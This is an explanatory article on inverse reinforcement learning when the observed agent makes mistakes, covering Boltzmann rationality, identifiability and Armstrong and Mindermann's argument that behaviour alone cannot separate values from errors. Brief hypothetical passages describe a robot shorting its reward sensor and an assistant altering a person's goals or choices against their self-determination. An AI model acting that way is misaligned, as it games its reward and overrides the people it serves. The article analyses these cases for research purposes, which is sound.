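# Inferring values from imperfect behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning when the agent makes mistakes

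## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and from what?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a goal, written as a numerical score, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts from the behaviour and tries to infer the score. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first treated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Researchers have since used IRL to model drivers' choice of route, to train machines from demonstrations and to study animals. Economists use a closely related method, called revealed preference, to infer people's preferences from their choices.

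People make mistakes, so their actions don't always show what they want. Someone who takes a slow road to work may like the view, or may be wrong about the traffic. To infer what a person wants from what they do, an observer needs some idea of how good the person is at getting what they want, and may not be able to learn this just by watching.

### A commute as a decision process

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decision-making. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another), and a reward function, which scores states and actions and represents the agent's values. Most versions add a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current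 state and action.

Maria, a commuter, can catch either a bus or a tram each morning. The bus gets her to work on time on 70% of days and the tram on 90%. Suppose arriving on time is worth 10 to her, arriving late is worth 0, and riding the crowded tram is worth −1. Ignoring discounting, the tram is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average and the bus 0.7 × 10 = 7.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. "Always take the tram" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". Regret is the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Maria's best policy is always to take the tram, so her regret would be 1 per morning if she always took the bus and 0.5 if she tossed a coin.

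Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for the function that turns an agent's reward function into a policy. The planner accounts for all of the agent's rationality and all of its errors. Given Maria's rewards, a flawless planner produces the policy "always take the tram", while a different planner could produce "board whatever comes first" from the same rewards. An explanation of her behaviour therefore needs both a planner and a reward function, together called a planner-reward pair. The pair is compatible with her policy if the planner turns that reward function into exactly that policy.

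IRL methods normally fix the planner in advance and solve for the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumed planner the behavioural model. The standard methods differ mostly in which behavioural model they use and in how they choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

### From behaviour to a reward function

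Ng and Russell assumed an agent that makes no mistakes. Each observed action must then be worth at least as much as every alternative, which gives a set of inequalities. If *w* is what punctuality is worth to Maria and *t* is what the tram ride itself is worth (its true value is −1), an observer who sees her take the tram every morning learns only that 0.9*w* + *t* ≥ 0.7*w*, or 0.2*w* + *t* ≥ 0. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates the general result that, for a given environment and policy, all the constraints are linear in the rewards, so the rewards that fit form a region with flat sides that a computer can work out directly. A reward of zero everywhere always lies in this region, because it makes all actions equally good.

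To pick one point from the region, Ng and Russell proposed a maximum-margin rule. It selects the reward under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by the largest total margin, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favours explanations with few non-zero rewards. This is a linear programme and quick to solve, but the rule is a heuristic, and Maria's case shows how much of the answer can come from the rule rather than from her behaviour. If *w* and *t* may each lie between −10 and 10, the margin is largest at *w* = 10 and *t* = 10, which describes a commuter who loves trams. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of reward, the answer becomes *w* = 0 and *t* = 10, a commuter who loves trams and doesn't mind being late. Both answers fit every morning perfectly but get the sign of *t* wrong.

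In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the search for a single answer. They start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible reward function before any observation, and update it with each action they see. The update requires the probability of an action given a reward function, and this is where a model of mistakes comes in. Theirs makes better actions exponentially more likely:

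P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and the sum runs over all available actions b. When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, its choices approach optimal ones. This assumption is called Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality.

For Maria with β = 1, the probability of the tram is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁷), or 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), which is about 0.73. She takes the tram on about 73 mornings in 100 and the bus, a mistake by her own values, on the other 27. With β = 3 she would take the tram on about 95. The probability depends only on β times the gap between the two values, which is 1 here, so the model implies that mistakes are rarer when they lose more value.

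An observer who knows that β = 1 watches ten mornings, and Maria takes the tram on eight of them. This record is about six times as probable under her true values as under complete indifference, so it is evidence against indifference. But a rival hypothesis, on which punctuality is worth nothing and the tram is worth 1, also gives a gap of 1 and predicts the tram on 73% of mornings. However many mornings the observer watches, the odds between this hypothesis and the truth will stay at their prior value.

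The choice of prior therefore matters a good deal. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, and a Laplacian prior (one that peaks sharply at zero) where most states probably have no reward. They also prove that if the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so its margin rule implicitly assumes that prior. They ran experiments on random decision processes of 10 to 1,000 states, with demonstrators that did not follow the Boltzmann formula. One had not finished learning its task, and another looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method still recovered more accurate rewards and better policies than the older algorithm. This is mild evidence that the method tolerates a wrong model of the agent, though both demonstrators were fairly close to optimal.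 The Bayesian method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampling method that needs less computation, scales better than the 2007 one and also handles continuous spaces.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived a similar formula in a different way. They wanted to model real driving, where the data are noisy and imperfect. Many probability distributions over routes match the average features of the routes drivers took, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The maximum-entropy principle selects the most spread-out of these distributions, which requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. If each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of the total reward along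 it. The same group modelled taxi drivers' route preferences from 100,000 miles of GPS records.

A later variant, maximum causal entropy, covers uncertain outcomes. Skalse and Abate describe such an agent as maximising reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. They suggest that a person of limited abilities might resemble this agent, because such a person may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with connections to miss. The causal-entropy and Boltzmann models are equivalent for Maria's single choice, but they differ in problems with several steps, because the Boltzmann agent rates each action as if it would make no further mistakes.

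### Why the reward and not a copy of the policy

Copying what somebody does is simpler than inferring why, and for many purposes a copy is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for wanting the reward as well: the machine may have to outperform the person, work in a new environment, or be open to inspection. If the city replaces Maria's tram with a ferry, a record of her past mornings won't show whether she should take it. An assistant that knows how much she values punctuality can at least use the ferry timetable to help decide. Skalse and Abate point out that a false reward function does no harm in imitation as long as the resulting behaviour is right, but is a failure when the aim is to learn what somebody wants, however well it predicts what they do.

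Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a machine needs a model of human mistakes to outperform the person it learns from. Machine learning ordinarily treats a more accurate model as a better one. But a perfectly accurate model of a person would predict everything the person does, including their mistakes, and a machine that acted on it would only mimic them. To do better, the machine has to discard some of the behaviour as error and treat the rest as evidence of what the person wants. The error model determines which behaviour to discard, and therefore what the machine should do differently, so Christiano concludes that "the error model isn't an afterthought".

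If Maria's 27 bus mornings are slips, an assistant helps her by steering her to the tram every day. But if she wants a quiet ride on those mornings, the same assistant makes her life a little worse by treating her choice as a mistake. A model that predicts "73% tram, 27% bus" is equally accurate in either case, so testing its predictions on more mornings won't show which explanation is right.

Christiano isolates the difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The observer has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". The problem is "easy" because data and computation are unlimited and a reasonable approximation is enough, but Christiano still considers it wide open. The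 error models in use are very simple, typically random noise that favours better actions, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes selected for evolutionary fitness. He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

He accepts that simple error models have worked in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he worries about tasks like designing a city or running a company. One reply is that an assistant may not need a full list of human errors. A short list of cognitive limits might cover the decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic, even if it leaves open what sort of city people would like to live in. That seems a sensible, more modest goal, but somebody still has to decide which limits belong on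 the list, and the lookup table doesn't identify them.

### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

The reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. It generally is not identifiable, even when the observer knows exactly how the agent plans.

Part of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Amin and Singh prove that a flawless agent behaves identically in every possible environment if all its rewards are multiplied by a positive number or the same constant is added to every state's reward. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) therefore describe the same incentives. The scale of the rewards does affect a noisy agent's behaviour. Doubling Maria's rewards would raise her share of tram mornings from 73% to 88%, but halving β would bring it back down, so an observer who doesn't know β learns only the product of β and the rewards.

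A less obvious source is shaping, whose general form Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada worked out in 1999. Shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to a state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along any path, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent's choices can't affect. In Maria's case, we could add 5 to the reward for boarding the tram and subtract 5 from the reward for riding it to the end. The trip is still worth 8 and her best policy is unchanged, but anyone reading the new reward table would think she loves catching trams and hates getting off them.

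Ambiguity can also come from the environment. Amin and Singh distinguish representational ambiguity, which exists in every environment (they include rescaling and the all-zero reward here), from experimental ambiguity, which remains only because the agent has never faced a choice that would resolve it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get some reward from a square y and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Its behaviour in this maze fits both explanations. If the walls are moved, the agent's route reveals that it values y. In another layout, it heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

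An experimenter can do the same to Maria by changing the timetable. If she again plans flawlessly, and she switches to the bus when it becomes as punctual as the tram, the observer can rule out that she likes trams. With her true values, she takes the tram exactly when its lead in punctuality is above 10 percentage points. By trying a lead of 20, then 5, then 12, and so on, the experimenter will close in on that threshold, and therefore on the ratio of *t* to *w*.

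The main algorithm of Amin and Singh generalises this. It first compares states in pairs to find the ones the agent values most and least. For every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and uses binary search to find the odds at which the agent is indifferent. Because one environment can include many such tests, the number of environments needed to estimate the values of *d* states to within an error ε grows only as log(*d*/ε). This is a strong result, but it requires an experimenter who can change the environment's dynamics at will, and Amin and Singh concede that nobody can. They therefore also tried 10 × 10 mazes in which the experimenter can only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the margin heuristic's largest error on any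 square averaged more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and penalty they could find.

Skalse and Abate find that, under the standard behavioural models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but they find no such guarantee for a new environment. For example, a reward of 9 for riding the tram and a reward of 10 for arriving on time by tram have the same expected value while the tram is punctual nine days in ten, but the expected value of the second falls if the service gets worse.

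Changing the environment can also expose some shaping. A reward adjustment tied to each actual move from one state to the next cancels in any environment, but many methods let rewards depend only on the state and the action. Suppose the bonus of 5 attaches to Maria's decision to take the tram and the penalty of 5 to the ride. If the tram is full one morning in five and she has to take the bus instead, she receives the bonus every day but the penalty on only four days out of five. The two no longer cancel, and a commuter who really had this reward function would behave differently from Maria.

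Theorists had already shown that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity for rewards of this restricted kind. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their expert follows the maximum-entropy model, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, they compute how much the expert's best policy would change if the reward changed slightly in each direction. If a change in some direction would not affect the policy at all, as with shaping, no number of demonstrations from that environment can reveal the reward in that direction. Their algorithm cycles through the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations from whichever environment is expected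 to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. They prove that the worst regret across the set of environments then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments.

On sets of 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial cycling needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that simple rotation reached with 100. This version often picked mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this type, the expert wanders at random, so the learner can infer that all reachable squares are worth the same.

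Villin and colleagues also tested how well the inferred rewards transfer to new environments. They trained on 100 demonstrations from ten environments that differed unevenly from one another, then measured the worst regret over 1,000 new environments. Active selection without the initial cycling scored 0.126, the two-phase version to which the proof applies 0.136, rotation 0.196, and IRL from one fixed environment 0.244. A plain copy of the expert's policy, also trained in one environment, scored 0.200. The reward inferred from a single environment therefore transferred worse than the copy did, which somewhat weakens the standard case for inferring rewards. Inferred rewards transfer well only if the observer has seen the agent in enough different circumstances.

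The experiments use small tables of states. A new environment can always depend on some aspect of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, and more demonstrations from the training environments will not reduce the resulting error. The guarantees also assume that the expert is optimal under its model and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. If the learner is wrong about this, it adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that not knowing the planner at all creates a further kind of ambiguity, which watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily remove.

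## Can a complete record of behaviour reveal both the values and the errors?

Armstrong and Mindermann isolate this ambiguity by giving the observer the person's complete policy, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, and full knowledge of how the environment works. More watching would add nothing, but the observer must still split the policy into a planner and a reward function without knowing either.

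In their model, rewards lie between −1 and 1, a policy picks one action for each state, and a planner doesn't have to be rational. A policy can still depend on past events, because the description of a state can include the whole history up to that point. The model can also imitate random choice.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 1) that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p turns R into π. To see why, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. This works for any R, so the complete record of behaviour, π, can't rule out any reward function.

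The other half of the theorem starts from the planner. By definition, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function, so the record can rule out a planner only if no reward function would lead it to the observed behaviour. The record can't even rule out flawless planning, because whatever the person does is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 to each action they take and 0 to the rest.

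Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. It is useful because it shows what a Bayesian observer lacks. The probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

This sum can't be computed without P(p), a prior over planners. Treating all planners as equally likely doesn't help. Suppose there are four possible policies, and rewards come in steps of 0.1, so that the number of planners is finite. Across all planners, each reward function leads to each of the four policies equally often. The observed policy therefore has probability 1/4 under every reward function, so seeing it doesn't change the observer's beliefs about the rewards.

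Changing the environment doesn't help either. An experimenter could alter the timetable to learn how much Maria values punctuality, but only by assuming that she plans flawlessly. The complete policy already includes her choice under every timetable, and a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce all these choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard the theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. The comparison is a little loose, since what somebody wants may itself be a fact about their mind. But the logical gap is similar, because inferring wants from behaviour requires an extra premise about how wants produce behaviour.

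### Five explanations of one man's meals

Omar always eats salad at home and cake at the café. Most people who know him would say he wants to eat healthily and gives in when the cakes are in front of him. The table lists this explanation and four others that fit his behaviour equally well.

| Explanation | How the planner chooses | Rewards | What an assistant maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
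| Reasonable pair | Takes the better meal at home, but takes cake whenever it is on display | Salad 1, cake −1 | Steer him to salad in both places |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Returns "salad at home, cake at the café" from any rewards | 0 for everything | Anything or nothing, since all outcomes score the same |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever he did | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for salad at home and for cake at the café, 0 otherwise | Keep his meals as they are |
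| Greedy pair with both signs flipped | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for salad at home and for cake at the café, 0 otherwise | Give him cake at home and salad at the café |
| Reasonable pair with both signs flipped | Takes the worse meal at home, but takes cake whenever it is on display | Salad −1, cake 1 | Steer him to cake in both places |

There are only four ways to combine the two meals with the two places, and each of the four non-zero reward functions ranks a different one highest.

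Three of these pairs are degenerate. The indifferent planner is a complete list of Omar's habits, paired with an empty reward function. The greedy planner is a simple rule that could apply to anyone, and all the detail about Omar is in its reward function. The flipped greedy pair describes Omar as reliably doing what he least wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p, written −p, as the planner that produces, for any reward function R, the policy p would produce for −R. Flipping the pair (p, R) gives (−p, −R), which produces the same policy because the two minus signs cancel. The flipped version of the reasonable pair describes a man who loves cake but, at home, always picks the meal he likes less.

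The greedy explanation is quite believable for two meals, since plenty of people like salad at home and cake when they go out. It becomes absurd for the rest of Omar's life, because it leaves no room for mistakes and so implies that he wanted to lose his keys and overpay for his car.

Asking Omar doesn't settle the matter. If he says he wishes he ate less cake, the remark is one more action in his policy. The indifferent planner can produce it, and the greedy pair can include a reward for making it. The remark is evidence about his preference for cake only if he is usually sincere and knows what he wants, and both are assumptions about his planner.

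### How badly could an assistant do?

An assistant that can't rule out any reward function might still look for a cautious plan that does tolerably well under all of them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already studied a problem of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their setup, an unknown corruption function turns the true reward in each state into the one the agent observes. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. They prove that if every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy available.

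Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to an unknown planner, which also stands between the true reward and what the observer can see. The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose the assistant's plan earns G according to R. According to −R, it earns −G. Let M be the most that any plan could earn under R, and m the least. The regret under R is then M − G. Under −R the best plan is the one that was worst under R, and it earns −m, so the regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, whatever G is, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Choosing the R with the widest range between M and m gives the bound. (Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so their mirror image is 1 − R, but the steps are the same.)

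For one meal at home and one at the café, with salad worth 1 and cake −1, M is 2 and m is −2. An assistant that serves salad both times has a regret of 0 if these rewards are right and 4 if the flipped rewards are. Tossing a coin for each meal gives an expected regret of 2 in both cases. No reward function in the allowed range gives the coin toss a higher expected regret, so the bound can't be improved for an assistant that may choose at random, although choosing this way hardly helps the person.

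The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't make a bad outcome likely. It also depends on treating every reward function as possible. Everitt and colleagues find their theorem unsurprising for the same reason: if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. They then assume that certain states are free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. All their positive results rest on this assumption, but it is not sufficient, because they show that a Bayesian agent that reasons about the corruption can still come close to the maximum regret. For Omar, the equivalent would be to assume that he chooses well at home. The salad would then show what he wants there, and if we also assume that his tastes are the same everywhere, the cake is a mistake. The record of his meals supports neither assumption.

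A NeurIPS reviewer objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's draft claimed a theorem Everitt and colleagues had already proved. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier setting had nothing to do with inferring rewards, but this did not persuade the reviewer. Carrying the result over does seem to have needed little work, and the published paper credits Everitt and colleagues with the bound. The reviewer also advised putting more weight on the argument about simplicity, which was new.

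### Why choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help

Observers in other fields deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations, a preference called Occam's razor. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, and a scientist who picks a simple one often predicts the next measurement well. One might hope that the reasonable account of Omar is also the simplest pair that fits.

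Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A string of a million sevens has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

Their argument uses six basic operations, each of which should take only a short piece of code:

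- attach the zero reward to a planner;
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function;
- apply a planner to a reward function, which gives a policy;
- flip the signs of both the planner and the reward function;
- turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it;
- turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop that goes through the actions and remembers the best one so far.

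The program for the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is, can produce Omar's policy by applying the planner to the reward function. Adding a few lines that turn this policy into an indifferent planner and attach the zero reward gives a program for a degenerate pair. The greedy pair also takes a few extra lines, and flipping its signs takes a few more.

How many lines depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann build this into their result. They call a language *c*-reasonable if going from any pair to one of the three degenerate pairs made from it, or to its sign-flipped version, never adds more than *c* to the length of the shortest program. With K for complexity, π for Omar's policy and (p\*, R\*) for the simplest compatible pair, Proposition 7 says that in such a language:

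K(degenerate pair for π) ≤ K(p\*, R\*) + c

Proposition 8 covers the sign flip. Flipping a pair adds at most *c*, and flipping it again restores the original, so the two complexities can't differ by more than *c* in either direction:

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

Suppose the simplest explanation of everything Omar would ever do takes a million bits and *c* is 200. All three degenerate pairs then take at most 1,000,200 bits. The reasonable pair, whatever its length, has a twin with the opposite values that is at most 200 bits longer or shorter.

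If a measure of simplicity added running time, or its logarithm, to the length of a program, it would penalise the greedy planner but not the indifferent one. To choose from a menu of 40 dishes, the greedy planner looks up the reward for each dish, and each lookup runs Omar's whole policy to check whether he would take that dish. The policy therefore runs 40 times instead of once. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in an appendix that the indifferent planner escapes the penalty because it never looks at the rewards and takes about as long as the policy itself, which is enough to defeat the proposal. They also sketch a proof that the greedy pair can avoid the penalty if planners may read the program that computes the reward. A modified planner then recognises a program of the form "run the policy and give 1 if the action matches", runs the policy once and returns its action.

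Limiting the complexity of only one component doesn't work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow a mixture that treats Omar as indifferent at home and greedy at the café. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect the reasonable pair to be simpler than such mixtures. Someone could keep banning bad pairs one at a time, but each ban adds information about which explanations are acceptable, so they would eventually have more or less specified the reasonable pair by hand.

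### What is proved and what is conjectured

Proposition 7 places the degenerate pairs near the top of the ranking, but the reasonable pair could still be at the very top. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, and that its complexity is well above the minimum (Conjecture 9).

"Near the top" is also imprecise, because it can cover very different odds. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a gap of three bits gives odds of 8 to 1, and ten bits gives about 1,000 to 1. If *c* were 200, the propositions would allow Occam's razor to favour the reasonable pair over all its rivals by enormous odds. The propositions are a much stronger result if *c* is only a few bits, but the paper doesn't calculate *c* for any actual language.

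The draft included a formal theorem about the reasonable pair. It assumed that facts about a person's biases remain complex by a certain margin even once the policy is known, and that margin was five times a constant that could itself be large. The reviewer who raised the question of priority found the assumption strong and unjustified and the factor of five contrived, but increased the score after reading the authors' explanation. The published paper drops the theorem and gives three informal arguments for the conjecture.

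Human error is complicated. In a well-known experiment on anchoring (the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgement), the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to account for the size of this effect, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are more prone to it. The planner and reward function together determine how much the person loses by acting as they do in each situation. For the degenerate pairs, this loss is trivial to specify, because it is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and the same at every step for the flipped greedy pair.

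They also argue that people's judgements of rationality vary in ways the policy doesn't determine. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them. The order of survey questions can also change what people say about their own values. A reasonable pair for Omar would therefore contain information about both Omar and whoever judged it reasonable.

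Their remaining argument is that philosophers, economists and others have long looked for a simple procedure for inferring what people want from their behaviour, and nobody has found one. The economists' method of revealed preference is simple, but it treats people as rational, which implies that somebody who fails an exam they could have passed wanted to fail.

I find the argument from variation in judgement the most relevant of the three, because the conjecture requires the reasonable pair to contain a lot of information beyond Omar's complete policy. Complicated human error doesn't by itself make the reasonable pair more complicated than its rivals, since the policy is already very complex and every compatible pair has to reproduce all of it.

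*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later and shorter statement of the case, centres on the point that biases and preferences together hold more information than even the full policy, so something other than the policy has to supply the difference. A compressed file that unpacks into a photograph plus a large, detailed and unrelated picture has to be bigger than one that unpacks into the photograph alone. In this analogy, the photograph is Omar's policy and the extra picture is the full table of how much worse off each mistake leaves him.

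A reader of that post doubted the premise, because behaviour contains much information that is irrelevant to what a person wants. The reply there was that total rationality explains all of human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. It has been proved that total rationality fits the behaviour, but the claim that it is strictly simpler just restates the conjecture. A useful account of what Omar wants could also leave out details such as how he holds his fork, which might make it much simpler than his exact policy. Occam's razor would still not be enough to identify that account, because the same few operations turn any approximate account into a degenerate one that is equally accurate and nearly as simple.

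The compressed-file argument works only if the extra picture is unrelated to the photograph. Suppose the shortest program that generates Omar's behaviour does so by representing what he wants, representing how he falls short, and combining the two. Then working out how much his mistakes set him back would take little extra code, and the reasonable pair would be the simplest explanation after all. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write one would be to write the reasonable pair and then add code to convert it. Propositions 7 and 8 are consistent with this possibility. The long failure to find a simple procedure is weak evidence against it, because nobody has tried the simple procedure of finding the shortest program that generates the behaviour and reading the wants off it. No computer could carry that procedure out, since no general method exists for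 finding the shortest program.

### The comparison with physics

A critic can extend this by applying the same construction to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with initial conditions and laws that produce everything that follows. One degenerate explanation starts from an empty void and has a single law, that the whole of history then happens. Another takes the whole of history as its initial condition and has laws that do nothing. Both can use the shortest program that generates history, so they are almost as simple as the best explanation, just as in Proposition 7. Yet most people trust Occam's razor in physics, so if the argument would discredit it there as well, the argument may be flawed.

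The comparison does show that Proposition 7 can't establish much without the conjecture, but the two cases differ in what the explanation is for. A physicist can rewrite the laws as "an empty void, followed by whatever the real laws would have produced" without changing any prediction or doing any harm. Rewriting Omar's wants as "nothing, plus a set of habits" also leaves every prediction the same, but an assistant that acts on the reward function now treats him quite differently. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which credits people with goals in order to predict what they will do, from the preference stance, which does so in order to find out what they want and satisfy it. A good explanation for one purpose needn't be good for the other.

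The critic can reply that physicists want more than predictions. Even with the complete history of the universe, they would still want to know what would have happened if something had been different, and for that they need the right division into laws and initial conditions. This is a fair point, but in practice physicists learn a lot about such questions by experiment. They set up the conditions they are curious about and see what happens, and a law that only lists past events cannot predict the result. Omar's observer has no such test left to run, because the complete policy already contains the result of every experiment on his behaviour.

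A better reason to believe the conjecture than the three in the paper is that the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour probably doesn't contain a planner and a reward function. It is more likely to describe something like a brain and a body, with many interacting parts and no single part that contains the person's wants. Any planner-reward pair would then have to be built on top of that program, and the shortest way to do so is to call the whole program an indifferent planner and attach a zero reward. The reasonable pair would need a long further specification of which processes count as wanting and which as error. This claim about how people work could be false, but it seems more plausible than the idea that the shortest description of a human being happens to be divided into the planner and reward function an assistant needs.

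People do appear to apply Occam's razor when they judge each other's motives. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, and only in public and to charities that achieve nothing. A sincere concern for the poor and a long list of excuses could explain this, and so could a wish to look generous. Most people would choose the second explanation because it is simpler. But both explanations assume that the man is fairly good at getting what he wants, so they use simplicity only to choose between two reward functions for roughly the same planner. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how to choose the planner as well.

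The sign flip is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest of all, its opposite is at most *c* bits more complex. Every scientific theory also has an equivalent with two cancelling minus signs, but nothing depends on scientists' preference for the plain version, because both make the same predictions. For Omar's assistant, the choice matters because the sign determines whether it picks salad or cake. If flipping the pair adds five bits, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the plain version, which is some help. But an advantage of a few bits could come from an arbitrary feature of the programming language, such as whether finding the largest number takes a shorter command than finding the smallest. Assuming that people are at least somewhat competent would rule out the flipped pair much more convincingly, though this is again an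 assumption about the planner.

Even high confidence in the correct reward function may not be enough. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that can either leave a person alone or alter them so that they flawlessly pursue a new goal of the assistant's choosing. The assistant is 97% sure that only the person's original goals count, and gives a 3% chance to a "twisted" reward function, under which the new goal counts once the person has been altered. Suppose the person would score 0.6 on their original goals if left alone. The assistant finds a new goal that is trivially easy to achieve, worth 1, and that barely interferes with the original goals, which still score 0.59. Altering the person then has an expected value of 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.59, or about 0.602. This is slightly more than 0.6, so the assistant would alter the person because of a reward function it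 thinks very unlikely.

If the person makes mistakes, the assistant gains by turning them into someone who pursues their original goals perfectly, even without the twisted reward function. For Omar, that might mean making him unable to eat cake. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their model does not yet include ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. An assistant could therefore infer Omar's tastes in food correctly and still do something he would hate, unless the reward function also includes how much he cares about choosing for himself.

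### The choice of programming language

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some programming languages. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair requires a very long program. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

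The *c*-reasonable condition rules out the most extreme examples. Suppose a language uses 0 for the reasonable pair and has short commands for the six basic operations. A short program can then produce a degenerate pair by applying these operations to 0. Giving the reasonable pair a short name therefore shortens the degenerate pairs too, and the reasonable pair is shorter only by the length of the added commands. To make the gap large, a language would need long commands for these operations, and it is hard to think of a reason to design it that way except to get the desired answer.

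A more realistic version of the idea uses a language that already has short words for temptation, forgetting, anchoring and so on. The reasonable account of Omar might well come first in such a language, and ordinary speech works roughly this way. But somebody had to decide that temptation is a kind of error and that a taste for cake is not. An observer who uses the language is relying on those decisions as well as on simplicity and behaviour.

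### What the theorems leave open

Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper makes strong claims about people but includes no experiments on them. This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, whose truth depends on what people are like, but not of Theorem 1 or Propositions 7 and 8, which need no data. The same reviewer pointed out that existing methods often perform well even though everyone knows the reward is ambiguous. They do so mostly in the narrow domains that Christiano also set apart, where people behave roughly rationally.

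Later researchers have mostly accepted the result and looked for ways around it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it as the reason methods that use behaviour alone have to make strong assumptions. It proposes collecting behaviour on some tasks where the reward is already known, and learning from those how behaviour maps back to rewards. For example, an experimenter could pay Omar for each salad he chooses at a counter full of cakes and see how often he slips. If the payment outweighs his other reasons for choosing, the slips are evidence about his planner that no record of his ordinary lunches contains. Using that evidence to interpret his ordinary lunches also requires assuming that he gives in to temptation in the same way when nobody is paying him.

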